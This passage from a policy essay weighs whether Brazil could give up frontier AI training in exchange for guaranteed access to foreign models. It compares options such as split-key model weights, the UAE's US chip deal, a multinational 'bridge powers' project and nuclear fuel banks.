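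Before June 2026, Leicht thought a cutoff would destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The damage may be smaller than that, since the European Union was negotiating for Anthropic's Mythos model within weeks of the June order. A promise of access would be more believable if the US government signed it too, listed the only grounds for suspending access, and put money in an account outside the United States that Brazil could claim after a breach.

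A model running in a Brazilian data centre would be harder to withdraw. The developer could send encrypted weights that the chips would decrypt only inside protected memory, so Brazilian staff could use the model but not copy it. If Brazil held the key to its users' data, the developer could not read their questions. But whoever holds the key to the weights decides whether the model runs. If the developer holds that key, it can refuse to unlock the weights after the next restart, so having the machine in Brazil gives little protection. If Brazil holds it, Brazil can keep running the model after a dispute, but the developer has to trust Brazil not to copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

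One compromise would be to split the key to the model's weights between Brazil, the developer and a neutral body, so that any two of them could unlock the model. Brazil would keep its access as long as the neutral body agreed that it was complying. The developer could still withhold newer versions, in which case Brazil's model would slowly become outdated.

Brazil could also own part of a large data centre jointly with other states. It would be entitled to a fixed share of the computing time, to use as it chose within the treaty's limits. The host country would still control the building, as France did with Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant on its soil. Iran acquired about 10 per cent of Eurodif in the 1970s. Its revolutionary government first abandoned the deal and later asked for its uranium, but France refused to deliver any. Spreading the machines over several countries would make the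 project safer for its members, because a host that seized one site would lose the use of the others.

Finally, the leading countries could share the economic gains from AI, for example by giving Brazil company shares or yearly payments. Shares are risky because companies can move profits out of reach and governments can freeze foreign-owned shares. Paying everything in advance would avoid that risk but remove Brazil's reason to keep complying, so yearly payments from a fund in a neutral country would probably work better. Money is still a poor substitute for access, because it would not help a hospital whose AI system had just stopped working.

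### What the United Arab Emirates received

Chatham House treats the United Arab Emirates as the model of a country that commits to one superpower in return for access. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it and run it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] and approved cloud service providers". The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments agreed to tighten checks on customers.

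The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). EnterpriseAM reported that the UAE would become the first country with nationwide access to ChatGPT and use OpenAI's tools in government, health care and education.

The chips took longer to arrive. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and the Saudi company Humain (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). About six months later the Emirati embassy in Washington announced the first delivery but didn't say how many chips it included (Wccftech, *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*). The first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, are now complete, according to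 *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). TrendForce estimates that they could hold about 100,000 chips when full (Gulf Today, 2025, *UAE to build the worlds largest set of AI data centres*).

In July 2026 the United States made further purchases much easier. The table shows the terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Buyer in the Emirates | Licence for advanced AI chips | Conditions |
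|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Not needed | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Not needed | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless Washington gives notice |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI | Not needed | Covers their subsidiaries, with no expiry date |
| MGX, an Emirati company | Needed | Washington intends to review applications favourably |
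| Other companies | Needed | May apply for approval, with a decision within 30 days |

Brazil's government, by contrast, has needed a licence for such chips since November.

The expiry date gives Washington a lot of influence over G42 and Core42, which must become American companies by then or apply again to keep their status. In July G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). The Emirates' leading AI company may therefore have to give up its nationality to keep its easiest route to chips, even though the country's AI programme is meant to be sovereign.

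### What the Emirates can still build

The July rule sets no limit on the models that the Emirates may train. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in the usual 16-bit format, so 35,000 GB300s equal nearly 90,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about five and a half months. Brazil's planned machine in Macaíba, with the equivalent of 3,100 H100s, would need more than 12 years.

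The Emirates are therefore a good example of a country aligning with the United States in exchange for access, but they have not given up frontier training. The reasons given in the rule are mostly military and commercial: Emirati help in the campaign against Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and stricter Emirati export controls. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return. Core42's chief executive says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), but his company is one of the main beneficiaries.

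Aligning with the United States has also had drawbacks for the Emirates. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country decided to replace the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones after Iran named the campus as a target. Chatham House warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and advises such countries to get written guarantees of access that include the conditions for suspending it. Some members of the US Congress now want tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, although Hancock quotes the view that Congress has limited direct power over licences.

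Brazil could not easily copy this bargain. It has much less capital than the Emirates to invest in America and no comparable military role. It does have the world's second-largest reserves of rare earths, according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*, and Lula has told Trump that any foreign investor may develop them if the refining takes place in Brazil. But Brazil wants to sell to everybody, while the Emirates got their terms largely by siding with the United States.

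### A joint project of "bridge powers"

Countries that don't want to depend on either superpower could build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", meaning countries with significant AI talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. One reason it gives is that they could share the cost of training, which is the same however many countries use the model. Each country would still have to pay to serve its own users.

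The partners would pool three things:

- Compute: Europe's public supercomputers would come first, followed by five planned "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each.
- Talent: the project would try to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from countries other than the United States and China, or work in one.
- Data: most training text is already public, so members would mainly share the cost of cleaning it and of paying experts to label examples.

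A few central sites would do most of the frontier AI development. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff, as members of the physics laboratory CERN do. In return, they would receive licences to the resulting models.

The budget looks too small. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, though they caution that such figures are unreliable. But Epoch AI already expects Stargate UAE alone to cost $38 billion, and Leicht's wider budget for a similar coalition was $500 billion over four years. The talent figure is also generous, because it includes foreign-born researchers who work for American companies and may not want to leave.

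The project would also need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that access to computing power "in practice" means US-produced processors. The US government could therefore block the project at the start, or attach conditions, as it did for G42.

If the partnership succeeded, it would give its members more of the control they want than a contract with OpenAI would. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of states with different interests would find it harder to decide to withhold a model than a single state would. A member that lost a vote might still lose access, unless it could keep its own copy of the weights. But if every member had a copy, a thief would need to steal only the least secure copy.

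The partnership would add another frontier builder, which works against a regime meant to reduce their number. It might still be an improvement if the members gave up their separate frontier projects and opened the joint one to inspectors. Abecassis and colleagues do not require this, since their aim is to reach the frontier. MIRI's draft treaty would ban the joint project outright, while Belfield's chip agreement could allow it if the host countries regulated it properly.

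Brazil's place would be uncertain. None of the blueprint's 29 authors works at a Brazilian institution, and Brazil's whole August package would pay for about 2 per cent of the projected 2028 cluster. If voting rights followed contributions, Brazil would depend on France and Germany instead of the United States. That might still be preferable, because even 2 per cent of the votes would give Brazil a right to be heard that it would not have as a customer.

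### What nuclear fuel banks achieved

Governments have already tried to discourage countries from enriching uranium by guaranteeing a supply of enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that has held about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. A country without nuclear weapons can apply to buy from it at the market price if the country accepts inspections and a political dispute has interrupted its normal supply. Russia keeps a similar reserve in Siberia, and the United States keeps one at home.

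No state is known to have given up uranium enrichment because of a fuel bank, and none has yet drawn on the one in Kazakhstan. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not ask users to renounce enrichment, partly because developing countries objected to any suggestion that they were giving up a right. Even so, Brazil abstained when the agency's board approved the bank in December 2010.

The Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, a year before that vote. The agreement gave them American nuclear cooperation and a promise that they could reopen the terms if Washington gave another country in the Middle East a better deal. They went on to buy four reactors from South Korea. The Emirates had no enrichment plant to close, no scientists in a rival programme to disappoint and plenty of money to buy fuel. Brazil, which had spent decades learning to enrich uranium,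 was a much harder case.

Fuel banks might have failed to change anyone's mind because the ordinary market already worked. A country that can buy uranium from several sellers has little use for an emergency reserve, and one that wants enrichment for prestige or as a step towards a bomb doesn't want a reserve. Access to AI is less secure, as the June cutoff showed, so a reserve might be more useful there.

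An AI version of the uranium bank could hold the encrypted weights of recent models in a neutral country and release them to any treaty member that a supplier had cut off without good reason. Uranium keeps for decades, but models go out of date, so suppliers would have to deposit new ones every few months. A reactor also uses up its fuel, while a country could go on running the weights after the dispute had ended. The weights would be useless to a country without chips, so the guarantee would have to cover chips too.

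### The objection from Brazil

Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, set out Brazil's view at a security conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026. He described an AI race between the United States and China, with Latin America and Europe outside it. He said technology "multiplies power, asymmetries and is never neutral". The Star reported that he wants Brazil to draw capital and technology from both sides and sees BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, as a way to keep that balance.

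Amorim distinguished multipolarity, where several countries hold power, from multilateralism, where countries make rules together. He warned that without multipolarity, major powers can use international organisations to pursue their own, often coercive, agendas. The MIRI draft nearly fits this description, since it gives the United States and China vetoes. A guarantee of access would not resolve his concern, because the same two countries would still control the technology and the rules.

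Luca Belli, a legal scholar at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio, asks for something easier to grant in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026). He calls sovereignty "agency under constraint". He thinks a country needs to be able to switch providers, impose conditions, adapt the technology and help write the rules, but does not need to copy the leaders' frontier projects. He suggests shared computing facilities and joint purchasing, with support from development banks, including the one the BRICS countries founded.

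Belli also criticises projects that governments call sovereign even though they lock the country into one foreign provider. A free national subscription to one company's chatbot would be the weakest offer by his test. A model that Brazil could inspect, modify and move to another supplier's machines would meet the test much better, even if it were a year old. A treaty could therefore satisfy Belli without letting Brazil train at the frontier, but only if Brazil also had a say in the rules.

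Brazil has pressed for that say in larger forums. It chaired BRICS in 2025, and at the Rio summit that July the leaders called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have access to the technology. The following month, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Both suit Brazil, which has long sought a permanent seat on the Security Council and prefers bodies where every state can speak, but neither can supply chips or stop a training run.

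These positions are partly self-interested, since a rule against technological denial would suit China as a seller and Brazil as a buyer. Such a rule also would not settle what to do if a model really is dangerous.

### Rules that could apply to everyone

Supporters of a treaty can point to civil aviation as evidence that common safety rules do not have to keep today's leading countries ahead. Brazilian, American and European regulators certified Embraer's E190-E2 passenger jet in 2018, and the Brazilian company competes with manufacturers from much richer countries. The safety rules are demanding, but no treaty reserves aircraft manufacturing for the countries that mastered it first, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons.

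For AI, the reply would hold only if the treaty contained terms like these:

- The same limit on training applies to every member, including the United States and China, and inspectors visit their data centres too.
- Countries without frontier models have votes on the limit, and no single country can veto an inspection of itself.
- The limit expires after a fixed term unless the members renew it, as Finke proposes.
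- Suppliers may suspend access only for listed breaches, and a body they do not control decides whether a breach has occurred.
- A member can reopen its terms if another gets a better deal, as the Emirates could under their nuclear agreement.

Even under these terms, countries would start out unequal, because American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained. The treaty could reduce this inequality by requiring the companies to provide those models to members, on national soil, at a regulated price. The companies would resist, and the most dangerous models might be unsuitable for sharing with anyone. In that case, a fair rule would also have to stop the owners from using them.

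Washington and Beijing could accept the clauses on suspension and equal treatment fairly easily. They would find it much harder to give up their veto or stop their own training runs, and neither showed any sign of being ready to do so at the September summit. If they refuse, Brazil could still promise restraint for five years at a time and keep its research team and chips working on smaller models. Brazil would then lose less if a supplier broke its word, and the supplier would have a reason to honor the agreement until the next renewal.
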